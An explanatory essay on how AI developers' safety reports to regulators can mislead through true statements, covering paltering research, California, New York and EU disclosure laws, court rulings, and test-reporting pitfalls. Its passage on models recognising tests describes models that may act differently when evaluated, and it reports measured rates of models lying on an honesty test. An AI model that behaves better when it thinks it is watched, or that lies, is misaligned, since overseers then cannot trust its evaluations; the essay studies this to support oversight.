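# What honest disclosure by AI developers to regulators should require beyond literal truth

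## How true statements mislead, and what AI developers must report

Disclosure laws for artificial intelligence require the companies that train the most powerful models to tell governments and the public what dangers they have looked for, what they found and what they are doing about it. The European Union, California and New York have all passed such laws since 2024, and the companies covered include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers write these reports about themselves, so it matters a good deal what counts as an honest report. The minimum standard is literal truth, but a report can contain no false sentence and still give a regulator the wrong idea of the danger.

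Suppose a developer accurately reports that in March its testers tried 400 times to get instructions for a nerve agent from the model and never succeeded. The developer leaves out that in April the same testers began asking follow-up questions and succeeded in 31 of 100 attempts.

If the developer had written that no tester ever succeeded, the statement would be false, and anyone with the April records could prove it. The sentence about March is a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because it leaves out a fact needed to qualify it. In a pure omission, the speaker leaves out a fact, but leaving it out doesn't make anything they did say misleading. If the developer also found that the model could break into a power grid's computers but published nothing about cyberattacks, that would be a pure omission, because readers wouldn't infer anything about power grids from a sentence about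 nerve agents.

The line between the last two depends on context. If the nerve-agent sentence appears under the heading "Results of our assessments of catastrophic risk", saying nothing about power grids also becomes misleading, because readers will assume that what follows is all the results.

### Why readers infer more than the words state

The standard account of such inferences comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's essay "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Grice held that people treat conversation as cooperative. A listener assumes that the speaker believes what he says, keeps to the point and gives as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires. When the literal words don't meet these expectations, the listener infers whatever further meaning would make the speaker cooperative. Grice called this inferred meaning an implicature.

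Paul Grice's best-known example is a teacher's reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, though the teacher never wrote that.

A reader of the March sentence reasons in the same way. The developer has the test results, and the reader wants to know whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent. A cooperative writer would mention a later success, because it would bear directly on that question. The writer mentions none, so the reader concludes that there was none. Each step is reasonable, but the conclusion is false. The two cases differ in a way that matters for regulation. An employer notices the omission because he knows that a reference for a philosopher should discuss philosophy, whereas a regulator who has never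 heard of the April tests is reassured because he doesn't know that anything is missing.

A speaker can also cancel an implicature. The developer could add "we have since run harder tests, with different results" without contradicting the original sentence. The false belief is therefore not part of the sentence's literal meaning, so a rule against false statements does not cover it. The developer can often prevent the false belief by adding a single clause.

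A regulator who assumed nothing beyond the literal words could learn very little from any report, so even one wary of a company with billions of dollars at stake has to assume some cooperation. There is also experimental evidence that people with good reason to be wary get misled anyway.

### The experiments on paltering

Paltering is the active use of true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) reports two pilot surveys and six experiments on it, most of them about bargaining over land or used cars.

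In the face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played the owner of land that was worth far more for commercial building than for housing. A trained research assistant played the buyer. Each seller was told to ask whether the buyer planned to build commercially, which the buyer always did. Some buyers admitted it, some lied and said they would build housing, and some replied, truthfully, that they had only developed residential property before.

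Ninety-two percent of the sellers who heard the truth afterwards believed that the buyer would build commercially, compared with 8 percent of those who heard the palter and 3 percent of those who heard the lie. The lowest price sellers would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. Although the palter was a true statement, the difference between its effect and that of the lie was not statistically significant on either measure.

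The researchers then told the sellers about the buyers' plans and asked them to rate the buyers' honesty from 1 to 7. Truthful buyers got 6.0, palterers 3.0 and liars 2.3, and again the last two did not differ significantly.

Palterers rate their own honesty higher than the people they mislead do. In an online version with 98 pairs of negotiators, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, after learning the facts, rated it at 2.8. Some of that gap may come from the instructions, since people easily excuse what an experimenter told them to do. But when 258 people judged the same misleading car sale, half as the seller and half as the buyer, those in the seller's role again judged it more favorably (3.4 against 2.5 on an index of honesty and trustworthiness). Of the online buyers told to answer honestly, 20 percent still paltered.

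The figure people usually quote for how common paltering is comes from a survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. Of these, 52 percent said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, against 21 percent who told outright lies, and 32 percent regarded their palters as honest. This survey is the weakest part of the evidence. Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, in 2025 after an investigation found misconduct in other papers of hers, which she denies. Three of her four co-authors state on *Living #49*, a Many Co-Authors page that records who handled the data, that Gino took part in collecting the data for this survey and for no other study in the paper, and the fourth does not know.

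In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. One group could tell the truth or lie, and the other could tell the truth or palter, which means to mislead with a true statement. Lying gave an 80 percent chance of a one-dollar bonus, paltering 60 percent, and telling the truth 30 percent. Although paltering was less likely to earn the bonus than lying, 71 percent of the second group chose to palter, while 55 percent of the first chose to lie.

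None of these people was writing to a regulator, and bargaining has looser norms of honesty, so the percentages should not be applied to AI companies. But the two sides would probably disagree there too. A writer who has checked that each sentence is true feels honest, while the reader judges the writer's honesty by the belief the text left him with. A company whose lawyers check a safety report line by line for accuracy could easily make this mistake without anyone intending to deceive. So whether a company has met its disclosure duty cannot depend on whether the writer feels honest.

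### Who must report what, and to whom

Four kinds of document matter in practice. A *safety framework* is a developer's published statement of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing its tests and safeguards. The third is a confidential summary of the risks from models the developer uses internally, and the fourth is a report after a serious incident. The rules described below are current as of December 2026.

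| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | On the developer's website | On the developer's website | To the Commission's AI Office |
| Report on a new model | On the website, by the time of release | On the website, by the time of release | To the AI Office, normally by the time of release |
| Risk from internal use | Confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Confidential summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services, every three months or on a schedule that office accepts | No separate summary |
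| Incident report | Office of Emergency Services | The same office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement by the Commission since August 2026 |

In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom approved the first of the two American laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places most of its duties on "large" ones, with over $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but their reports on new models need to cover only details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to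 which outside evaluators took part. They may put all this in a system card.

The law largely lets the company decide what these summaries contain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the committee's hearing that September, describes the bill as "very light-touch", requiring developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk but setting no particular standard for the explanation. According to the analysis, legislators had responded to opposition by dropping a requirement for an independent audit from 2030 and replacing public disclosure of the risk assessments for internal models with the confidential summary.

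New York followed with the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and amendments aligning it with California's law in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two states require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports. Another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, calls them identical, but the wording differs. California's text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" matters such as danger thresholds and safeguards, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company that writes one framework for both states would be wise to write it for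 New York, where a vague passage is easier to attack.

New York's office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so its list may grow without a new statute. (The Act has a further filing called a "disclosure statement", but the required contents are names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and nothing about safety.)

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The details are in a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the code, the regulator gets the fullest account, and the public gets a summary where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. The American states rely mainly on public disclosure. Apart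 from information about incidents and internal use, Californian officials see only what developers publish on their websites.

### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

In the United States, a valid federal statute preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. A president's order cannot do that by itself. As of late November 2026, Congress had passed no such statute, and both state laws stood.

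Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the executive branch's main attempts to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would give way where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Such pressure can work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its Act with a milder one in May, before a court had decided the suits against it. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that other states were regulating AI more, not less.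 According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public.

The more serious threat to the state laws is in Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft in June, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft in September that would also override state AI laws. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the House draft, now have a bill before the House called the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the areas that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. But on November 19 Trahan called for "floor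 preemption" instead, under which any state law more protective than the federal one would survive. The choice matters to anyone drafting a stricter duty of disclosure for a state. Such a duty probably could not survive the bar, but it could survive under a floor if it were found more protective than the federal law, though it is not settled who would decide that.

### Why the regulator depends on the developer

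Any government that receives these reports will know mostly what the developer puts in them. Before release, a model runs on the company's own computers, and the company keeps the test logs and the record of what testers tried and abandoned. Neither state law gives the office receiving the reports a right to run its own tests. A large developer must report how far outside evaluators took part, but it appears that it can lawfully report that none did.

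New York's legislators recognized part of the problem. They wrote in the opening findings of the New York State Senate's text that not all developers provide information that is "consistent and sufficient", and that disclosure therefore has to be mandatory, standardized and objective. But on risk, the Act mostly requires summaries, and the developer decides what goes into them. Readers are also especially likely to draw Grice's inference from a summary, because they naturally suppose that the writer kept whatever mattered most.

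An official cannot easily make up for this by asking questions, either. Rogers and colleagues recount an earlier experiment by Maurice Schweitzer and Rachel Croson on the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Sellers never mentioned the fault to buyers who didn't ask about it directly, but were far more likely to admit it when asked. A buyer of a used computer knows that hard drives fail and can think to ask about them, but an official who has read about the March tests would first have to learn that there were others.

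## How accurate test results give a false picture of safety

An official who doesn't know which tests a developer ran can still put the same questions to every developer on a standard form. The form has to anticipate the ways in which a true result misleads. Suppose the developer in the nerve-agent example files this report:

> In March our testers tried 400 times to get instructions for a nerve agent and never succeeded. On our 200-question chemistry test the model scored 48 percent, below our danger threshold of 50 percent. We rate the risk of chemical misuse as low.

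Both results are accurate. Whether they justify the last sentence depends on facts that only the developer has.

The most detailed template for such a form is STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether an AI model could help with chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 items that a report on such a test should contain, chosen after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard measures only the quality of the reporting, so a report on a bad test can get full marks as long as it lets readers see that the test was bad.

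Later that year, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. All three reports lacked the same seven items, including full details of how testers got answers out of the model and a statement of what result would have disproved the developer's conclusion. The audit is a little hard on the companies, since STREAM did not exist when they wrote their reports, and all three auditors had helped write the standard.

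### Few tries and weak elicitation

The true success rate can be above zero even if all 400 attempts fail. If the true rate is p, the chance of 400 failures in a row is (1 − p)^400. At a rate of 0.75 percent that chance is about 5 percent, so the March result rules out rates above roughly 0.75 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not lower rates. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

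Whether 0.75 percent is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A developer could fairly call a 2 percent success rate "rare", but it gives an attacker an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. At 0.75 percent, the chance is still 53 percent. So despite the developer's perfect record, an attacker could be more likely than not to succeed within 100 tries.

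Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again. An attacker who keeps repeating the same prompt therefore does worse than the formula suggests. For this reason, developers should report on the form how many different prompts the testers used, how often they tried each one, and how many prompts succeeded at least once. Developers already know how to count this way. In a physics test in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), a problem counted as solved if at least one of a model's eight attempts was correct.

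The 0.75 percent ceiling also holds only under the conditions of the test. With follow-up questions, the April success rate was 31 percent, about forty times that ceiling. The difference comes from elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools, further training or repeated tries. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which individual elicitation techniques raised models' scores enough to rival those of much larger models.

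Test results also depend on computing power, because current models do better on hard problems when they can reason for longer. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, argues that most safety frameworks predate such models, and that developers should estimate what a model could do if someone spent, say, $1,000 on running it.

A test's answer format can hide a model's improvement. OpenAI's report on o3 gave it 59 percent on a virology test, the same score as the earlier model o1. The models only had to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later had both models find all the correct answers, which is harder, and o3 scored 44 percent against 35 for o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version had reached its limit and could no longer measure the difference between the two. OpenAI was not concealing anything, since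 it had named the format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation on format only afterwards. But a reader who did not know the test would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

For elicitation, the form should cover the prompting method, the tools, the computing budget, the hours testers spent, the languages tested, and any departure from the method the test's designers recommend. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) discloses that, because of a settings error, the refusal rates in the company's earlier cards came only from English prompts, although the test set covered six languages.

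### One configuration out of several

The hypothetical developer ran its chemistry test on five configurations of the model, which differed in their instructions and in how long the model could reason. They scored 48, 52, 55, 57 and 61 percent, and the developer reported only the 48 percent score.

Luck alone will often produce a reassuring result to report. If each of five variants has a 30 percent chance of falling under the danger threshold, the chance that all five stay above it is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. So in 83 percent of cases the developer will have at least one result under the threshold. (That again assumes independence. Variants of one model tend to do well or badly together, which brings the figure down towards 30 percent.)

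The best-documented case of such selection involves companies that wanted high scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by letting users choose between two anonymous answers. The paper found that the site let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies, but they support their case with data on two million comparisons and accept that there are good reasons to test unreleased models privately. They want the site to cap the number of private variants and publish every score.

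McCaslin and colleagues raise the possibility that a developer would be tempted to pick the lowest score in a danger test. The choice of configuration can decide whether a model passes. MASK, a test of honesty, compares what a model says when it has a reason to lie with what it says it believes when asked separately, and counts how often the two answers conflict. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), that model lied on 47 percent of the questions when it reasoned before answering and on 63 percent when it didn't. xAI's limit was 50 percent. The company published both figures, but if it had published only the first, the model would have seemed to comply.

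A form can prevent this by requiring developers to list every configuration they tested, with all the scores, and to note which configurations customers can use. Where a configuration has no score, the developer should explain why. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, gives no MASK result for the mode in which several copies of the model work together, and explains that the test's instructions interfere with those the copies need.

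### An earlier or different version

Developers keep training a model while they test it. If a developer tests a version from March and releases one from May, its report describes a version the public can't use.

Google faced criticism over a case of this kind in February 2026. On the 12th it released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons at length. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind published results in mathematics, coding and science, but none on safety.

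Gallagher gives the fullest account of Google's explanation in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies. A Google spokesperson first told the group that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done further safety tests on the model, and that these had shown it was safe to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days after the update, and the new Deep Think turned out to be a way of running that model. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that Google had by then corrected its first statement. Google maintained that its safety framework did not strictly require new tests for the update. The framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits Google to new tests when an update brings "meaningful new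 capabilities or a material increase in performance".

The results, when they came, supported Google on the danger itself. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card, the company reported a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode" and found that the model had not reached any of its critical capability levels. The card also describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro. That may be what the spokesperson meant, but the phrase could cover a changed setting or months of further training. For a week, people outside Google had to judge a new model by its predecessor's tests. (The framework that Google adopted in April 2026 makes it easier to see when the company reassesses new versions, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.)

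Developers should state on the form the exact model version behind each result and the exact version released. If the two differ, STREAM also asks for an estimate of the difference in capability. A developer that relies on an earlier model's evaluation should have to give both models' scores on the same general tests. In this case, an official who saw 31.1 and 84.6 percent side by side would have known to ask for more.

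xAI's card for Grok 4.20 discloses that the company gave outside evaluators an early version of the model, but not what they found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods. A developer should state which version the evaluators received, how long they had it and what they concluded.

### Safeguards on in the test and off in use

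In the hypothetical developer's chemistry test, a filter blocked 30 of the 200 questions, and the developer counted those as wrong answers. The model got 96 questions right, which is 48 percent of all 200 but 56 percent of the 170 that reached it. If business customers can switch the filter off, 56 percent is the better estimate of how the model would perform for them.

Testing a model with its safeguards off measures what it can do, while testing it with them on measures how much the whole product will help an attacker who doesn't try to get around them. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) puts both kinds of result in one table. On a test of writing working exploits for known software flaws, Grok 4.5 scored 80.4 percent with its safeguards off, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 0.0 percent. According to a footnote, Opus 4.8 refused to attempt the tasks. Someone who skips the footnote will conclude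 that Opus 4.8 can't do this kind of hacking, but the test didn't measure whether it can.

Safeguards can also look stronger in a test than they are in use. In the *Grok 4.1 Model Card*, xAI accurately wrote that its filter "refuses almost all direct requests" for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. The filter missed 3 percent of direct requests about biology, but 20 percent when testers added text designed to trick it. The company printed both figures in a table, but an official who read only the sentence would have to notice that "direct" excludes requests with such text added.

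The form should require results with safeguards on and off, the number of refusals and how the developer scored them, and an account of any attempts to get around the safeguards. Both sets of results are necessary because models don't always score higher with safeguards off. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 did better on two tests with safeguards on, perhaps because the training that stops a model from refusing can also make it less capable.

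### Averages that hide the worst case

Of the 200 chemistry questions, 40 were about working out why a reaction had failed, which is where an amateur would most need help. The model got 34 of these right (85 percent), but only 62 of the other 160 (39 percent). The overall score of 48 percent is correct, but it is far below the model's score on the questions about failed reactions.

Google DeepMind published enough detail about Gemini 3.1 Pro to show how an average can obscure a strong result on one task. It reported that the model averaged 1.27 on a set of AI research tasks, up from 1.04 for its predecessor but below the company's alert threshold. On one of those tasks, speeding up a training program, the model cut the running time to 47 seconds, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Whether the average or the best result matters more depends on the danger. Automating a whole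 research job requires competence at most of its parts, so an average is a reasonable measure of that risk. An attacker seeking a weapon may need only one complete answer, so the best result may matter more for that risk.

STREAM asks for the mean score and, particularly for open-ended tests, the maximum, along with the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty. A regulator's form should also require separate scores for each group of questions, with the groups fixed before the test. Otherwise the developer could divide the questions afterwards so that every group looks harmless.

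### A threshold moved after the result

The last problem with the 48 percent result is the threshold reported beside it. The developer had set the threshold at 45 percent before the test, but after seeing the result it decided that 45 had been too cautious and raised it to 50. It may have had good reasons, but the official sees only that the model passed, not that it would have failed under the original threshold.

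xAI's record shows that a limit can stop constraining a company even when the number stays the same. In August 2025, the company published a rule for releasing models, which *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes as "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model whose dishonesty rate was 71.9 percent.

| Model | Date of card | Test | Dishonesty rate |
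|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | MASK | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | MASK | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | "MASK-Rectified" | 0.67% |

In its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI says the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect the model to be widely used as a general assistant. xAI also suggests that the result may be partly due to its safety training, which teaches the model to answer everything that isn't clearly criminal. But the rule has no exception for programming models, and the card says people can use this one for general chat. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with a model that acts on its own. The card never mentions the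 50 percent limit, so a reader who had not seen the framework would not learn that the model had exceeded it.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published that December to comply with California's law, keeps the limit, but xAI changed the test. For Grok 4.20, it used a modified version and compared the result, 27 percent, with 43 percent for the older Grok 4. xAI had reported the same 43 percent before modifying the test, and the card does not state whether it tested Grok 4 again. For Grok 4.5, xAI stopped counting answers as lies when the model is obviously playing a role, which is sensible because playing a role isn't lying. xAI also now calls the result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Readers cannot tell from the card whether Grok 4.5's rate of 0.67 percent reflects a more honest model, more lenient grading or both.

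*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* makes the more basic criticism that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe. If that is right, passing any version of the test would have been weak evidence of safety. STREAM addresses this by asking developers to explain which danger each test measures and why the test is a suitable measure of it.

The form should require the threshold, the date the developer set it, and every later change with the reason. If the developer has changed the test, it should give at least one model's score under both versions, so that readers can separate the effect of the new test from a change in the model. If the developer releases a model that exceeds the threshold, it should state the threshold next to the result and justify the exception there.

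A regulator should also ask how human experts scored, because officials can learn little from a model's score without that comparison. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts on the same six tests. The model had beaten the experts on three and may have equaled them on the others.

### A risk category left out

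The hypothetical filing covers only chemistry, and even the most detailed questions about the chemistry test would not reveal a finding that the model could attack a power grid. STREAM would not help either, because it applies only to chemical and biological tests.

Companies' safety frameworks are weak on identifying risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks, and the median score was 18 percent overall and 16 percent for identifying risks. A framework combining the best practices of all twelve would score only 47 percent on risk identification.

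Developers can also drop categories of tests from one report to the next. xAI's April 2026 card for Grok 4.20 included a test of manipulation and an audit of whether the model would sabotage its user or xAI. The card for Grok 4.5, published three months later, has neither and gives no reason. xAI says the later card's "primary purpose" is to show where the model is most useful. Someone who read only that card would not realize that anything had been dropped. xAI handled this better in 2025, when it named the three tests it had skipped for Grok Code Fast 1.

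The remedy is a fixed list of risk categories on the form. For each one, the developer would state whether it tested the model and, if not, why not. The developer should also list every test that appeared in the previous report but not in this one.

### A model that recognizes the test

All these items assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. That may be false, and xAI concedes in its framework that a model may change its behavior, "intentionally or unintentionally", when it recognizes a test.

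Suppose that in 52 of the 400 attempts in March, the model wrote in its reasoning that the request was probably a safety test. Leaving those attempts out raises the ceiling on the success rate only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.86 percent. The bigger problem is that the model may have recognized other tests without writing it down. If it did, even a long run of refusals is weak evidence of how it will treat a real attacker.

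Measurements of how often models recognize tests are still rough. xAI reported that Grok 4.20 mentioned being tested in 9 percent of its audit scenarios, about the same as two earlier models, and warned that this "does not rule out unverbalized awareness". Another method is to show a model two transcripts, tell it that one is from a test, and ask which. A comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* points out that this gives an upper bound, because the hint makes the test much easier to recognize. The first method probably gives too low a figure and the second too high, so it would make sense for regulators to ask for both figures.

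The ability appears to be growing. Google DeepMind tested how well Gemini 3.1 Pro understands its own situation, for instance whether it can work out how often someone is checking on it. The model succeeded almost every time on three tasks that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its results on the other tasks were erratic, so Google judged it below the alert threshold.

On the form, a developer should state how it checked for signs that the model knew it was being tested, how often it found them, and whether the model behaved better in those runs. It should also describe what it did to make the tests realistic. If the developer didn't check for these signs, the form should require it to say so, because an official could easily take silence to mean that the model hadn't noticed the test.

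## Choosing the words of the prohibition: false, misleading or incomplete

However good a regulator's form is, the law also needs a clause that forbids bad answers, and one adjective in that clause can decide whether a developer has broken it. Suppose the developer in the nerve-agent example files this:

> Our testers, all trained chemists, worked with the model in March. They tried 400 times to get instructions for a nerve agent and never succeeded.

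The claim about the chemists is false, because none of the testers had studied chemistry. The claim about the 400 attempts is a half-truth, because in April the same testers succeeded in 31 of 100 attempts. The report omits that an outside laboratory tested the model, although the law requires the developer to state how far outsiders took part. It also omits an engineer's discovery, made during other work, that the model could break into a power grid's computers. That discovery was not part of any risk assessment, and no rule requires the developer to mention it.

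A ban on "false" statements clearly covers only the claim about the chemists.

### What a ban on "false" statements leaves out

The leading American ruling on this point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson borrowed $110,000 from a bank in 2011, $20,000 in 2013 and $89,000 in 2014, a total of $219,000. The bank failed in 2017, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, became responsible for collecting its loans. The FDIC's loan servicer billed Thompson $269,120.58 for the three loans plus interest. Thompson phoned to dispute the invoice, saying he had "no idea where the 269 number comes from" and that he thought he had borrowed $110,000.

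Prosecutors charged Thompson under a statute that makes it a crime to knowingly make "any false statement" to influence the FDIC's action on a loan. A jury convicted him. He argued that he had told the truth, since he did borrow $110,000 and only later borrowed more. The lower courts thought this made no difference because they read the statute as covering misleading statements too.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a misleading statement can be true, that a true statement is not false, and that this statute bans only false ones. In an example he took from the oral argument, a surgeon tells a patient, "I've done a hundred of these surgeries," but 99 of those patients died. The sentence is true, but it misleads because the patient will assume the operations went well.

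Roberts also compared the statute with other federal laws. Many of them, including several in the same criminal code, ban "false or misleading" statements, and "misleading" would be redundant if "false" already covered everything misleading. The Court had used the same method in 1997 to hold that this statute covers even unimportant falsehoods, because it doesn't mention materiality while other laws do. Anyone drafting a disclosure law should therefore expect a court to treat a missing word as a deliberate choice.

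The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether a reasonable jury could find Thompson's words false in context, so the ruling did not clear him. Thompson conceded that the same words would have been false in reply to the question "did you borrow $269,000?" Justice Samuel Alito, in a separate opinion, gave the example of a girl who has eaten all twelve cookies on a plate and, when her mother asks whether she ate them all, says, "I ate three." Alito regards that as false because, in context, the girl is claiming to have eaten only three.

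Alito added that no clear line separates statements that are false in context from those that are merely misleading. If he is right, a ban on "false" statements loses much of its main advantage, which is that everyone can tell in advance what it covers.

The Court dealt with true but evasive answers half a century earlier, in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston, a film producer, testified under oath at a hearing about his company's bankruptcy. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any. Bronston replied that the company had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was also true, but he had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and had drawn checks on it.

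The Court unanimously reversed his perjury conviction. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the lawyer should have noticed that Bronston had answered about the company instead of himself, and should have asked again. He also worried that letting juries convict witnesses for an "intent to mislead" would put honest ones at risk, since they often give muddled answers under pressure. *Perjury Cases*, a Justice Department guidance page for prosecutors, accordingly treats evasive but literally true answers as outside the perjury statute.

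Most of this reasoning does not apply to AI safety reports. A witness answers questions that someone else has chosen, and a lawyer who notices an evasion can follow it up immediately. A developer chooses what goes into its report, and the official reading it may have no reason to suspect a gap. Burger drew much the same distinction in a footnote, where he noted that fraud law goes further than perjury law in punishing true but misleading statements because in fraud the speaker selects and arranges the facts.

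In another footnote, Burger discussed the trial judge's example to the jury of someone who entered a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how often, said five. He doubted that this answer to a specific question about a number could be called even "technically true". So if a regulator asks on a form how many attempts have succeeded in all tests to date, a developer that answers "none" when some have succeeded has made a false statement. If the regulator doesn't ask for that number, the March sentence is only misleading.

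Defining a term also lets a court find a claim false when it would otherwise be too vague. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a March 2025 ruling in an investors' suit against General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise. Executives had called the cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4". The court allowed the claim about "Level 4" to go ahead because an engineering standard defines that term. It rejected the claim about "fully driverless", which investors would have taken to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car.

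Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements because it is harder to test against a definition. Statements in a safety report should be easy to test, so the regulator should define terms such as "attempt" and "safeguards off" on the form and require developers to use them as defined.

### Half-truths and silence in securities law

American securities law prohibits half-truths separately from false statements. Rule 10b-5(b), an antifraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), bans untrue statements of material fact. It also bans omitting a material fact "necessary in order to make the statements made" not misleading. Under the second ban, our developer would have to add the April results to its sentence about March.

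In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether that ban also covers silence. Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil containing about 3 percent sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5 percent by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the heavy oil had declined, and its share price fell 41 percent.

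Moab Partners, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), citing another SEC rule, Item 303, which requires companies to disclose known trends that are reasonably likely to materially affect their revenue or income. An appeals court agreed that breaking Item 303 could be enough to support the suit.

The Supreme Court unanimously held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), an antifraud rule. The rule refers to "statements made", so an investor must first identify a statement and then show that the omission made it misleading. A company that says nothing on a subject has made no such statement, even if another rule required it to speak. The omission may still be unlawful, and the SEC can still enforce Item 303 itself.

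Moab and the federal government had argued that investors know companies must report such trends, and so take silence in a mandatory filing to mean there are none. This is a plausible account of how people read, and Grice described the same inference. The Court rejected the argument as a reading of the rule because it would have made the words "statements made" meaningless.

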